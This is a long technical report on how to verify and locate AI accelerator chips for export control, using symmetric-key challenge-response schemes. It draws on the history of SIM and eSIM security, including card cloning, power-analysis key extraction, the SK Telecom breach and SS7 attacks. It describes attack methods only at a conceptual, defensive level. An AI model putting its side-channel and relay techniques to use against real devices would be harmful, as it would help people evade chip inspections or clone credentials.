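The key holder calculates the expected response before the visit, so the response can cover only facts that the key holder knows or can guess. These include the chip's identity and the approved firmware versions, because the vendor has a list of them. Ordinary attestation has a similar limit when the device returns only a fingerprint. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, notes that the checker must then know which states the device's memory could be in.

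If the vendor has approved five versions of the firmware, the key holder can compute five expected responses to the same challenge. This adds 64 bytes to the vector, and the inspector can identify the version the chip is running by which response matches. The same method works for settings, but ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, and one response for each would take up 16 kB. If the chip responds separately for each setting, 20 expected responses are enough, and these take up 320 bytes.

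As in ordinary attestation, the fingerprint has to come from the chip's hardware. TCG's DICE architecture, which its 2020 specification builds on, does this with a small circuit. When the device starts, the circuit combines the device's secret with the fingerprint of the first code the device loads, then blocks access to the secret. The code receives only the resulting key. If anyone has altered the code, the key is different and the device gives wrong answers.

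Much of what an inspector might want to know is impossible to predict, including how many hours a chip ran last week, which other chips it exchanged data with, and how much computation it spent on a training run. If the firmware isn't on the approved list, a precomputed response shows only that something is wrong, not what the chip is running.

### Reports that the inspector could forge

The simplest way to authenticate a free-form report is to add a session key to the vector. The chip derives the same key from its root key and the challenge, writes its report and attaches a MAC. *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) describes VRASED, an attestation system for small devices that already calculates its answers in a suitable way:

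H = HMAC(KDF(K, Chal), AR)

K is the device's root key, Chal is the challenge and AR is the memory the device reports on. In VRASED, the checker has K. But the inner key, KDF(K, Chal), works for only one challenge, so a key holder could give an inspector that key and the challenge without revealing K. The inspector could then authenticate one report, whatever it contained.

The inspector could also change the report. In the toy example, the session key for challenge 53 is 67. A chip reports that it ran for 31 hours and attaches the tag 77, the last two digits of 67 × 31 = 2,077. The inspector also has the session key, so they can change the report to 90 hours and the tag to 30, because 67 × 90 = 6,030. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes a kind of signed report that would prevent this.

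Such a report is therefore poor evidence against the owner, and the key holder can't settle a dispute by recomputing the MAC, because the inspector had the session key too. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) addresses the same problem in arms control, where the host country and the monitor each suspect the other of forging data and may have to convince third parties. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) combined secret-key and public-key cryptography in a "Red Box" for monitoring nuclear warheads. The box verifies that data came from authentic equipment, then signs the data and sends it to the host, which reviews it and forwards it to the monitor. A data centre could have a similar box that checks its chips with symmetric keys and signs the results.

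Carelessness with the keys could let other people forge reports as well. Hu's *Symmetric key algorithm based Initial Attestation* describes how a design for small devices from the chip company Arm avoids one such mistake. Each device makes a public identifier by hashing its secret key. If the key is long, the MAC calculation also hashes it first and uses the result as the working key. An identifier made with a single hash would then be the working key itself, and anyone who received one genuine report could forge others. The design therefore hashes the key twice to make the identifier.

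Hashes could also stop the inspector from forging reports. For each bit of the report, the chip and the key holder would compute two secret answers, one for 0 and one for 1. The key holder would give the inspector only the hashes of these answers, much as a 5G operator does with its expected response. The chip would then release the answer that matches each bit, and the inspector could check it by hashing it. The inspector couldn't change a bit without knowing the other answer. Leslie Lamport published this method in 1979 as a one-time signature. A chip could apply it to a 256-bit fingerprint of the report, so the report could be any length. Each vector would then need 512 hashes, or about 16 kB, and the year's 520,000 vectors would take up 8.5 GB, which still fits on a cheap memory stick. If the key holder deposited the hashes with a court or treaty body before the visit, the inspector could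 show the report as evidence to anyone who trusts the key holder.

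## What a correct response proves about the device that gave it

Even if the key holder and the inspector are both honest, a correct response shows only that something with access to the chip's root key answered the challenge. The owner could have copied the key to a laptop and sold the chip. Or the chip could be in another country, with the owner forwarding the challenge to it over the internet. Mobile operators have had to deal with both problems.

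### How researchers cloned early SIM cards

2G operators could choose their own algorithm for computing the response and the cipher key, but most used COMP128, which the industry kept secret. In April 1998 Marc Briceno, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner showed that anyone who could send enough challenges to a card using COMP128 could recover its root key. Different challenges produced the same output too often, and these collisions revealed parts of the key. Goldberg (1998) wrote in *Cryptanalysis of the GSM Identification Algorithm* that there were about 80 million GSM phones and that most of them relied on COMP128.

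The attacker needed the card and a card reader. Goldberg's mailing-list message *TIME Magazine on GSM cell phone crack* (1998) gave the expected number of challenges as 175,000. The card answered 6.25 challenges a second, so this took a little under eight hours, after which a PC needed about five seconds to recover the key. The method worked on more than 90% of keys. By 2004 an improved attack needed only 20,000 challenges, according to *How Deep Learning Helps Compromising USIM?* (Brisfors, Forsmark and Dubrova, 2020). At the same speed, that would take under an hour.

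Wagner told RFE/RL that a computer connected to a phone could use the copied data to make calls, and that the network would treat them as the real customer's. Similarly, a laptop could use data copied from an AI chip to answer for the chip when it is missing.

Each card had its own root key, so an attacker needed hours with each card to extract it. But the cards shared an algorithm, so the discovery of one flaw made most of them vulnerable. Goldberg also suspected that a fake base station could carry out the attack by radio, because a 2G card answers any challenge.

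3G blocked this approach because the card responds to a challenge only if AUTN contains a valid MAC. To collect 20,000 responses, the attacker would have to get 20,000 real vectors from the home operator.

### Keys that leak through the power supply

AUTN doesn't stop an attacker from measuring the card while it works. The card has to run f5 and f1 with its root key to check the MAC, even if it then refuses to answer. In *Small Tweaks do Not Help* (2015), Liu, Yu and colleagues exploited this by sending cards random challenges and recording the power each card used while rejecting them.

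A processor's power use depends slightly on how many 1s are in the data it is handling. An attacker who knows the challenge can predict the power use for each of the 256 possible values of one key byte and see which prediction best fits the recorded power use. Working through a 16-byte key this way takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every possible key.

Liu and colleagues recovered the secrets of all eight 3G and 4G cards they reported on. Three cards needed 200 recordings and 10 minutes each. The other five needed 1,000 recordings and 60 to 80 minutes each. The operators of those five had also added secret constants to MILENAGE, but these didn't prevent the attack. *Cloning 3G 4G SIM Cards With A PC And An Oscilloscope* (Yu, 2015), a conference presentation of the work, lists demonstrations in which a duplicate card made phone calls and reset the password of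 a payment app. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the cards were typical, and they told the operators before publishing.

Other cards did better. In 2018 Devine, San Pedro and Thillard, in *A Practical Guide to Differential Power Analysis of USIM cards*, tested nine cards for the French cybersecurity agency and extracted the key from only one. This took 4,000 recordings, which they collected in 80 minutes with an oscilloscope costing about €400. They warned that the other eight might also fail if someone spent more time on them.

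Brisfors and colleagues then attacked the same card model that Devine and colleagues had broken. They trained neural networks on tens of thousands of recordings from one card and used them on a second, identical card with a different key. They recovered the second card's key from four recordings on average, and never needed more than 20. The conventional method needed about 300 with the same equipment, which cost less than $1,000 without the PC. They tested only two cards of one model, so how common the weakness is remains unknown from this experiment. But it shows that separate keys offer less protection than they seem to, because although an attacker still has to measure every device, what they learn from the first makes the rest much quicker to break.

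### One broken eSIM and many operators

An eSIM is a chip, usually built into the phone, that can download SIM cards as software. Each download, called a profile, includes a root key. Security Explorations' *eSIM security* describes how, in 2025, the research lab broke into a removable eSIM card that ran software from the company Kigen and extracted the card's private key. Operators rely on that key as proof that they are sending a profile to a secure chip.

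With this key, the lab could download profiles to an ordinary computer and read their secrets. It did so with profiles it had bought from AT&T, Vodafone, Orange, China Mobile and others. It didn't try to take other people's profiles, and it shouldn't be able to once their owners have downloaded them.

On 4 July 2025 the lab put the same Orange Poland profile on two cards in two phones. When it switched on the second phone, that phone began receiving the calls and texts, and the first stopped receiving them without showing anything unusual. Sequence numbers don't expose the clone, because each copy receives only rising numbers. An operator could notice one subscriber registering from two phones, but an inspector wouldn't get that clue, because a smuggler would keep the real chip away from the inspector's network.

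Security Explorations and Kigen disagree about the cause. Kigen's *KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) blames a standard test profile with publicly known keys, which let anyone holding the card install a malicious application. It says that most eSIM chips aren't vulnerable and that all Kigen's customers have received a patch. Security Explorations replies that the test profile was only one way in, and that the real fault lay in how the card ran applications. *Preventing the misuse of an eUICC Profile* (2025), guidance from the mobile industry's association, GSMA, covers the misuse of management keys to install such applications. The need to hold the card gives phone users some protection, but it wouldn't reassure an inspector of AI chips, because a data-centre owner always has the chips.

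Separate keys limited the damage in one respect. When the lab opened two profiles belonging to one Orange customer, the profiles had different authentication and management keys, so reading one profile's keys didn't reveal the other's. But the lab had used a single card's private key to open new profiles from operators on several continents. It also told Kigen that cards sold under different brands contained the same internal key.

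An AI chip vendor could avoid both mistakes by writing root keys into chips at the factory, instead of sending them later to any device with a valid certificate, and by not using the same maintenance key in every chip. The Kigen card had certified protection against physical attacks, but the lab got in through its software. The block that answers an inspector would be safer if it couldn't run downloaded code.

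### When the owner is the attacker

A SIM card mainly has to withstand a thief who has it for a few hours, since subscribers don't want anyone to clone their cards and run up their bills. An owner who wants to secretly sell AI chips has years to extract their keys, with full control of the power supply.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, but with AI chips the users themselves could be the attackers. They adopt a scale that distinguishes between owners who would spend heavily but don't want to be caught and owners who don't care whether they are caught. Measuring a chip's power use suits a secretive owner because it can be done without leaving a mark on the chip.

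Separate keys help a chip inspector more than they help a mobile network. An owner who wants to sell 200 chips has to extract 200 keys without destroying the chips, because nobody will buy a chip that has been ground down to read its memory. Petrie also recommends a different secret for each block, so that reading one doesn't unlock many.

Extracting the keys might still be profitable. If the chips leaked as badly as the slowest card that Liu and colleagues tested, 200 keys at 80 minutes each would take 267 hours, or 11 days with one set of equipment. If the owner made $10,000 on the sale of each chip, the total would be $2 million. The main threat Petrie considers is a much better-funded clandestine project, with a budget of about $1 billion.

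Limiting the number of challenges, which Goldberg suggested for SIM cards in 1998, wouldn't be enough. If a chip waited an hour after every wrong MAC, an owner could still make 1,000 recordings in six weeks. A permanent limit on wrong MACs would be stricter, but the owner could use it up on purpose and then claim that a fault had stopped the chip from responding. The owner could also record genuine challenges. Two inspectors who each check a chip weekly would give the owner 208 recordings in two years, more than were needed for three of the eight cards.

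The block therefore has to leak very little, so the protected AES circuits are worth their extra area. None of these researchers measured an AI accelerator. Its power draw could mask the signal from a small circuit, but the owner can stop all other work on the chip while measuring.

### Passing the challenge to a chip elsewhere

Relaying a challenge is easier than extracting a key. A SIM server holds racks of cards and can connect them over the internet to radio modems in another city or country. When a mobile network challenges a modem, the modem forwards the challenge to a card and sends back the card's response. The response is correct and comes from a genuine card, but the card isn't where the radio is. Fraudsters use this equipment, often called a SIM box, to pass off international calls as cheap local ones.

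The U.S. Secret Service (2025) announced in September that it had found more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards at several sites around New York, and linked them to telephone threats against senior officials. All the sites were within 35 miles of the United Nations, according to Fortune (2025). The seizure is good evidence of how many cards one operation can run, but not of how far the cards were from the radios they served.

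An AI chip's response would be just as easy to relay. The challenge and the response each fit in a single network packet, so a cheap computer in the approved data centre could forward the challenge to the smuggled chip and send back the response. The challenge would be genuine, so the chip would answer it correctly. Signing the response wouldn't help, because the owner could relay a signed response too.

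During a visit, the inspector can disconnect the server from every network, plug in a laptop and send the challenge directly. If the chip is abroad, it won't receive the challenge and there will be no response. A dummy card containing a copied key would still pass, so the inspector should also look at the hardware. Between visits, when the inspector can't disconnect the server, they can measure how long the response takes.

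### What a timed answer shows

In the method that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed answer. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Each extra millisecond of response time allows the chip to be 100 km further away if the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light through fibre, so the distance rises to about 150 km if the owner might use a radio link.

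| Round trip | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

Suppose the owner's licence is for Singapore, and a landmark there gets an answer in 3 ms. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 26 ms by fibre or 17 ms by radio. But it could be in Johor Bahru, about 25 km away across the Malaysian border. That distance adds a quarter of a millisecond, which normal variation in network delay can easily hide. Where a border is this close, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that satellite links might give better accuracy, though the owner would probably have to install an antenna.

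An owner can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow answer may only mean that the network was busy, so the landmark should repeat the measurement and use the fastest result. If that result still doesn't rule out a forbidden country, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the regulator could assume the chip is in one. This would catch more smugglers but also penalize honest owners with poor connections.

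The calculation also has to allow for the owner's best possible connection. Internet traffic rarely takes a straight route, so some location systems assume a lower effective speed. If a regulator assumes 60 km per millisecond of round trip, an answer after 3 ms seems to put the chip within 180 km, but an owner who has rented a direct private fibre could have it 300 km away. For a firm limit, the regulator has to use the maximum physical speed and accept a larger radius.

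With several landmarks, the chip must be where their circles overlap. A landmark close to the declared site is the most useful, because a chip far away can't answer it in time. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers might flood landmarks with traffic or tamper with their clocks. They also describe a 2024 protocol by Sheng and colleagues that tolerates a certain share of compromised landmarks.

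The method is already in commercial use in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which estimates location partly from network delay. The method can only catch a dishonest owner if a machine outside the owner's control does the timing. O'Gara and colleagues still list as open questions how accurate it is in and around countries under export controls, and whether it could work for millions of chips and for data centres with no outside connection. Timing also can't detect a copied key, because a laptop in Singapore with the chip's key would answer in well under 3 ms.

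### Timing an answer with symmetric keys

The physics is the same whichever kind of key the chip uses. But with signatures the landmark can choose its challenge at the last moment, while with one-time vectors the key holder has chosen it in advance. If the owner steals RAND and AUTN from the landmark an hour early, they can send both to the chip in Shenzhen and store its response on a computer in Singapore, ready to send as soon as the landmark starts its clock. Giving the landmark only a hash of the response, as 5G does, wouldn't help, because the owner gets the response from the chip.

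The landmark therefore has to add something unpredictable of its own. Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn published a method for contactless cards in 2005 that could be adapted to vectors:

1. The key holder uses the chip's root key and RAND to compute two secret lists of 128 bits, and puts both in the vector in place of the expected response.
2. The landmark sends RAND and AUTN to the chip, which makes its usual checks and computes the same two lists. Nobody times this step.
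3. The landmark picks 128 random bits, sends them and starts its clock.
4. For each 0, the chip returns the bit at that position in the first list. For each 1, it returns the bit from the second list. It does this only once for each pair of lists.

With lists of only four bits, 0110 and 1011, the random bits 1010 would produce the answer 1110. An owner who stole RAND and AUTN could still question the chip early, but would have to guess the landmark's random bits. Half the guesses would be right. For the rest, the owner would have the bit from the wrong list and an even chance of answering correctly. The owner would therefore have a three in four chance of getting each bit of the answer right, and about a one in 10¹⁶ chance of getting all 128 right. Hancke and Kuhn send one bit at a time because their devices are very close together. Over hundreds of kilometres, all 128 can go in one message.

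The amount of data is manageable. Suppose each vector contains lists for 20 timed attempts, so that the landmark can use the fastest, and three landmarks check 10,000 chips every week. Each vector would be 672 bytes, and a year's supply would take up about 1 GB.

The landmark could still invent a result, because it has both lists, and a thief who copied them could answer from anywhere. Lamport's one-time signatures would prevent both, because the landmark would hold only hashes. Each attempt would need 256 hashes, or about 8 kB, which would increase the year's supply to about 250 GB. That is still practical to store, but with ordinary digital signatures the landmark would need only one small public key for each chip.

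The one advantage of symmetric keys here is speed. A small AES circuit can compute an answer in microseconds, while a slow security processor might take several milliseconds to sign one, and each millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius. A device can avoid that delay and still use signatures if it signs after the timing ends. In a protocol that Stefan Brands and David Chaum published in 1993, the device returns simple bits while the clock is running, then signs a record of the exchange.

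## Attacks on the links and databases behind the scheme

Extracting keys from chips one at a time is slow. A thief who gets into the factory that loads the keys, the database that stores them or the links that carry vectors could take thousands at once without touching a chip. 3GPP's *Study on Long Term Key Update Procedures (LTKUP)* (2019) lists seven ways in which a SIM card's root key might leak, five of which don't involve the card. The study describes the resulting loss of security as "catastrophic".

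### From the card factory to the operator

The card maker usually generates the root keys, writes one into each card and sends the operator a file with copies. According to 3GPP, a typical file covers 10,000 to 100,000 subscriptions. 3GPP doesn't standardise the transfer, so each operator has to make sure it is secure.

GSMA's non-binding *Security Guidelines for Exchange of UICC Credentials* (2020) allow two ways of making the keys. The card maker can generate each key at random and send it to the operator. Alternatively, both companies can calculate the keys from a shared master key and a different input for each card, so neither has to send the keys to the other. As a simplified example, if the master key is 12 and the rule is to multiply it by the card's number, card 3 gets the key 36 and card 4 gets 48. Anyone who steals the master key can calculate every key in the batch. GSMA therefore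 recommends keeping master keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that calculates with keys but doesn't release them.

When keys are sent, GSMA recommends that the sender encrypt each key separately, encrypt the whole file again, and send it over an encrypted connection. GSMA rules out email and password-protected ZIP files, and advises against ordinary couriers and unencrypted file transfer.

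The two companies also need a first shared key to protect the others. GSMA suggests making it from several shares, each known to a different employee, and posting the shares separately in tamper-evident bags. The recipient must confirm that one bag has arrived unopened before the sender posts the next. For example, if the shares are 1011 and 0110, XOR combines them into the key 1101. A thief who opens only the first bag learns nothing about the key, because the second share could turn 1011 into any of the 16 possible keys.

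GSMA also runs a scheme that audits card factories and accredits them for up to two years. Accreditation is compulsory for makers of eSIM chips and voluntary for makers of ordinary SIM cards, but GSMA advises operators to buy only from accredited factories.

The best-known attack at this stage came from governments. In February 2015 The Intercept published documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described how British and American intelligence agencies had collected SIM keys in 2010 as card makers sent them to operators. Gemalto, then the largest card maker, investigated and concluded that the agencies had probably broken into its office networks. It said they could not have stolen keys on a massive scale, because by 2010 it was already using a secure transfer system with most customers. Outsiders can't verify this, but Gemalto's defence implies that its other customers were exposed.

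### Loading keys into AI chips

For AI chips, the equivalent stage is the production step that writes each chip's root key into its antifuses. Nvidia and most other vendors don't own factories, so a contractor might do this in a country that neither the vendor nor the key holder controls. An HSM on the production line could generate the keys and encrypt the key holder's copies before releasing them, so the contractor's staff would never handle a readable file.

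Random keys would be a better choice here than keys derived from a master key. At 32 bytes each, 100,000 random keys take up only 3.2 MB, so deriving them would save very little storage, and a thief who stole the master key could calculate all the others. But a single 3.2 MB file could still hold the keys for most of the chips that a frontier developer uses for a training run.

The vendor's factories would also need audits. GSMA's scheme is a reasonable starting point, but its audits protect operators from careless suppliers. Audits of AI chip factories would also have to consider that the factory's host government might want the keys, as the British and American governments apparently did in 2010.

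### The SK Telecom breach

On 18 April 2025 SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, noticed a large amount of data leaving its network. Intruders had broken into its Home Subscriber Server, the 4G database of subscriber records, and reached the authentication keys, according to the *SK Telecom Breach Cyber Threat Advisory* (2025) from USFK, the US military command in South Korea. The country's privacy regulator later concluded that the leak affected 23,244,649 users and exposed 25 kinds of data, including phone numbers and SIM authentication keys (Yonhap News' *SKテレコム 過去最大の課徴金取り消し求め提訴＝個人情報流出で* (2026)).

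The Korea Times' *SK Telecom fined $97 mil. over April data breach* reports that the regulator found SK Telecom had not encrypted the keys, had neglected access controls and had been slow to tell its customers. In August 2025 the regulator fined the company 134.8 billion won, or about $4 per user, the largest fine it had ever imposed.

SK Telecom offered every subscriber a free new SIM card. Customers who accepted had to authenticate their banking apps again, and criminals soon began sending fraudulent messages about "free SIM replacement". USFK also advised customers to sign up for a service that blocks unauthorised SIM changes, which gave them some protection until they got a new card.

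SK Telecom sued on 19 January 2026, a day before the deadline, and asked the Seoul Administrative Court to cancel the fine. It argues that the regulator should have considered the 1.2 trillion won the company had committed to compensation and security, and that no financial incidents had been reported (Cho (2026), in *SK Telecom files legal challenge to record $91M fine after data leak*). The regulator promised to defend the fine (Lee (2026), in *Korea privacy chief vows to fight SK Telecom suit*). The case still appears to be pending. About 9,000 subscribers have brought a separate suit, according to Financial News' *Was My USIM Data Also Hacked?* (2026).

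Someone could have used the keys even if SK Telecom is right that nobody lost money. 3GPP points out that operators can often detect a cloned card but will find it much harder to detect someone who only listens. A thief with a root key and the operator's secret constants for MILENAGE or a similar algorithm can decrypt new calls and old recordings without sending anything to the network. The constants provide limited protection, because an operator often uses the same ones for a large batch of cards or even for all of them.

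A smaller breach at KT, a rival operator, caused losses without exposing any keys. Criminals used femtocells, which are small base stations for homes and offices, to make unauthorised payments worth about 240 million won from 368 customers. The regulator fined KT 54 billion won in July 2026. 안 (2026), in *'개인정보 유출' SKT 1348억, KT 540억⋯"매출 산정·유출 규모 달라"*, quotes an official who explained that the regulator classed KT's leak as less serious than SK Telecom's because it affected only 16,647 people and included no authentication data. This seems sensible, since stolen keys remain dangerous for as long as the cards are in use.

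### The key holder's database

A database of root keys for AI chips would be much smaller than SK Telecom's. It would also be easier to isolate, because the key holder's computer could stay offline, while a mobile operator's database has to respond to requests at any hour. The key holder should still encrypt the keys, but encryption alone wouldn't stop an intruder who controlled the computer, since it has to decrypt the keys to use them.

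GSMA's *Security Guidelines for User Equipment and UICC Credential Storage* (2025), published eight months after the SK Telecom breach, therefore recommend doing both the decryption and the calculation inside an HSM. If an operator calculates vectors in advance, it should store them in an HSM too. The guidelines also recommend measures against dishonest staff, such as requiring two people to approve each sensitive operation, or splitting a key so that any two of three employees have to cooperate to use it.

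An HSM wouldn't stop an intruder from asking it for vectors, so the key holder would also have to limit what the HSM calculates, for example to one vector per chip, per inspector, per week. An intruder who took over the computer for a day could then steal at most a week's vectors and none of the keys.

The key holder would need backups, because if it lost the only copy of the keys, nobody could check the chips again. GSMA recommends encrypting backups and keeping the encryption keys somewhere safe, such as a second HSM. But each backup is another copy that somebody could steal, and it is hard to prove that an old copy no longer exists. GSMA acknowledges in its guidelines that without verification, "keys may not be deleted in all cases".

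An unnoticed theft would be the worst outcome. SK Telecom discovered earlier malware infections only while investigating the 2025 leak, according to the official 안 quotes. If a key holder learned in 2030 that someone had copied its database at an unknown date, inspectors would have to question every electronic check they had made since the database was created.

### Outsiders who ask for vectors

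A thief can also ask the home operator for vectors. 2G and 3G networks send requests to each other over Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), which engineers designed for a small group of telephone companies that trusted one another. An SS7 request includes the sender's claimed identity but no cryptographic proof of it. Someone who hacks an operator, bribes an employee or rents access from a small network can therefore send the same request as a genuine roaming partner and receive valid vectors.

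In December 2014 the German researchers Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl demonstrated several SS7 attacks at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg. Engel showed how to locate phones and divert calls. Nohl showed that someone who had recorded encrypted 3G traffic by radio could ask the victim's network for the session key and decrypt the recording. He also described how a fake 3G base station could get the vectors it needs through the same kind of request. In 2017 criminals in Germany used SS7 to divert the text messages that banks sent to confirm transfers, and emptied customers' accounts.

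4G replaced SS7 with a protocol called Diameter. Diameter can run over encrypted connections, but these usually protect only one stage of a message's journey, so the companies that carry messages between operators can still read them. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, warned in 2018 that the industry was repeating its SS7 mistakes with Diameter and might do so again with 5G. Attack rates are hard to establish because only operators that examine incoming requests can count the false ones.

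### Filters and protected connections

GSMA's filtering rules for SS7 divide messages into three categories. Messages in the first should only come from inside an operator's own network, and those in the second should only come from a visiting subscriber's home network. An operator can block both at its border if they come from anywhere else. Requests for vectors are in the third category, messages that visited networks legitimately send from abroad, so the operator has to judge whether each one is plausible. If the French subscriber's phone was in Lyon ten minutes ago, a request from another continent is suspicious, but a request from Japan the next morning might be genuine.

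Operators can also limit the damage from requests they wrongly accept. GSMA recommends sending at most five vectors per request in 4G and earlier networks, and capping the number of requests from any one source. GSMA's *Security Guidelines for UICC Profiles* (2024) recommend setting the card's age limit so that unused vectors expire in less than two weeks. They acknowledge that an operator may need a longer limit for devices that rarely connect, or may set no limit.

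The security company Enea reported in July 2025 that a surveillance firm had been evading some operators' SS7 filters since late 2024 by encoding the subscriber's number in an unusual way. The firm was seeking locations, but a filter that fails to decode the number can't check a request for vectors either. In April 2025 Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, banned operators from leasing their SS7 addresses to other companies and allowed a year for most existing leases to end. The ban makes access harder to rent in Britain, but an attacker can look for a lessor in another country.

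5G protects the connection between operators. Each operator sends its roaming messages through a security proxy at the edge of its network, and the two operators' proxies authenticate each other with certificates and encrypt their traffic. The home operator can then verify which partner sent a request, and the companies that carry the messages between them can't read the vectors. This doesn't help if the partner is dishonest or an attacker has taken over its systems.

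The protection has also been slow to reach travellers. It requires both operators to run a complete 5G core network, and a phone that shows a 5G symbol abroad has often connected through a 4G core and Diameter. A subscriber's card also uses the same root key in every generation of network. As long as the home operator still answers requests over SS7, an attacker can request 3G vectors for a subscriber who normally uses 5G, and use them if the subscriber's phone accepts 3G.

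### Getting vectors to an inspector

An inspection scheme could avoid most of these problems because it has far fewer participants. A large mobile operator has to answer hundreds of partners within seconds, while a key holder might serve a few dozen inspectors who know weeks in advance how many vectors they need. An inspector could collect the vectors in person on an encrypted memory stick and get the password separately.

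The chip owner would be the main person with a reason to steal the vectors. In the basic scheme, each vector contains the expected response in readable form. An owner who copied the whole batch before the visit could program a laptop to answer any challenge the inspector picked, so random sampling wouldn't help. The real chips would never receive the challenges, so the inspector couldn't detect the theft from their sequence numbers.

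The key holder could give the inspector hashes of the responses instead, as 5G does. A stolen batch would then be useless to an owner without access to the chips. But as with timed checks, an owner who had sold the chips to a cooperative buyer could still collect the correct responses from the chips in advance. The inspector would have to keep the challenges secret until the check, even when disconnecting the server from the network.

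### What each theft allows

The consequences depend mainly on whether the thief gets vectors, which run out, or root keys, which don't.

| What the thief gets | What it allows in 3G roaming | What it allows in a chip inspection | How long it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | posing as a network to one phone, once | answering one challenge to one chip | until someone uses it or it expires |
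| A week's vectors for 10,000 chips | posing as a network to each of 10,000 phones, once | passing that week's electronic checks with no chips present | until the inspector gets a new batch |
| A factory file with 100,000 root keys | cloning those cards and decrypting their traffic | answering every challenge to those chips, from anywhere | until someone replaces the keys |
| The whole database | the same for every subscriber | the same for every chip in the scheme | until someone replaces all the keys |

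The chip column assumes that the vectors contain readable responses. If the key holder discovers that someone has stolen vectors, it can tell inspectors not to use them and issue a new batch the same day. The theft of root keys is much harder to repair.

### Replacing a leaked key

When 3GPP studied the problem, mobile operators had no standard way to change the root key in a card they had already issued. They had to replace the card or, for an eSIM, download a new profile. A download is cheaper, but the customer has to agree to it and may lose data stored in the old profile. According to the study, replacing cards is especially costly when they are in machines that are hard to reach.

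SK Telecom's 1.2 trillion won response package comes to about $37 per affected user, and the new SIM cards cost much less than that because the package also covers compensation and general security spending. An AI accelerator with a fixed root key can't get a new one, so the whole accelerator would have to be replaced. At perhaps $30,000 each, replacing 10,000 of them would cost $300 million. No government or vendor is likely to spend that much because of a leaked database, so inspectors would probably have to give up electronic checks on those chips and go back to inspecting them physically.

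Spare keys would be a much cheaper solution. In one of the designs that 3GPP examined, the card maker puts several root keys in each card but sends the operator only the first. After a leak, the replacement works as follows:

1. The operator asks the card maker for the next key.
2. It sends the card a protected command that allows a change of key.
3. It makes a new vector with the new key. The card finds that the MAC is wrong under its old key, tries its spare keys and switches to the one that fits.

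Suppose a chip's leaked key is 36 and its spare is 47. The key holder makes a vector from the spare with sequence number 25 and challenge 53, which gives an AUTN of (81, 0, 44). With the old key, the chip recovers 8 as the sequence number and calculates a MAC of 57, which doesn't match the 44 in the AUTN. With the spare, it recovers 25 and calculates a MAC of 44, which matches, so it switches to the spare. Anyone who stole the old key can then no longer answer for the chip.

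Eight 256-bit keys would need 2,048 antifuses, about as many as Petrie's off-switch would use in five years of daily licences. Someone other than the key holder would have to store the spare keys, or one break-in could expose them all. As 3GPP says of the SIM version, the design doesn't help if the thief was in the factory when the keys were made. The chip shouldn't try its spare keys every time it receives a wrong MAC, because the owner could then send it random challenges and work out the spare keys from its power use before anyone needed them. The command in step 2 prevents this, as long as the owner can't forge it.

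3GPP concluded in 2019 that these designs didn't need a binding standard, and recommended describing two of them in a further report. A chip vendor would have to include the spare keys in the original design, because it can't fall back on sending out replacements as an operator can with SIM cards.

Alternatively, the vendor could put the root key in a small separate chip on the accelerator's circuit board. A technician could replace this chip for a few dollars, but the owner could also remove it, leave it in the approved data centre to answer the inspector, and sell the accelerator.

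## Which parts of the scheme survive a quantum computer

A large quantum computer would leave the exchange between a SIM card and its home operator mostly intact, because the exchange has no public key to attack. But 5G uses public keys to conceal the phone's identity, protect the links between operators, and download root keys to eSIMs. A chip inspection would also have to deliver keys and vectors safely, so symmetric keys in the chips would solve only part of the problem.

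### How Grover's algorithm searches for a key

To find a root key, an attacker needs something to test guesses against. Mitchell (2019), in *The impact of quantum computing on real-world security*, a case study of 5G, points out that one challenge and response recorded from the radio link would be enough. An ordinary computer tries the possible keys one at a time, while a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm works on all of them together. It gives each key an "amplitude", a number whose square is the chance of reading out that key at the end.

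Suppose that there are only four possible keys. Each starts with an amplitude of 0.5, or a 25% chance. One step of the algorithm has two parts:

1. The computer calculates the response for every key and reverses the sign of the amplitude where the response matches the recorded one. If the third key is correct, the amplitudes become 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25.
2. It reflects every amplitude around the average, so that *a* becomes 2 × 0.25 − *a*. The three wrong keys drop to 0 and the correct one rises to 1.

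Reading out the result now gives the correct key with certainty. With the 100 possible two-digit keys in the earlier examples, seven steps give a 99.5% chance of reading out the correct key. In general, searching *N* keys takes about (π/4)√*N* steps, so finding a 128-bit key takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps, slightly fewer than 2⁶⁴.

Searching 2⁶⁴ keys is feasible for ordinary computers, because thousands of them can share the work. The steps of Grover's algorithm, however, must run one after another, and each includes a complete calculation of the response. At a billion steps a second, which is very optimistic, one quantum computer would need about 460 years to find the key of one SIM card. A million quantum computers would shorten the search only a thousandfold, so it would still take five and a half months.

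### Whether 128 bits are enough

Mitchell knew that the search is hard to divide, but chose to be cautious and treat a 128-bit key as no better than a 64-bit key is today. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, also halve the effective key length. But Ericsson engineers Preuß Mattsson, Thormarker and colleagues (2026) write in *Migrating telecom to quantum-resistant cryptography on a global scale* that the 128-bit algorithms in 5G and earlier networks will remain secure. They note that NIST, the US standards institute, uses the difficulty of finding an AES-128 key to define the lowest of its five levels of quantum resistance.

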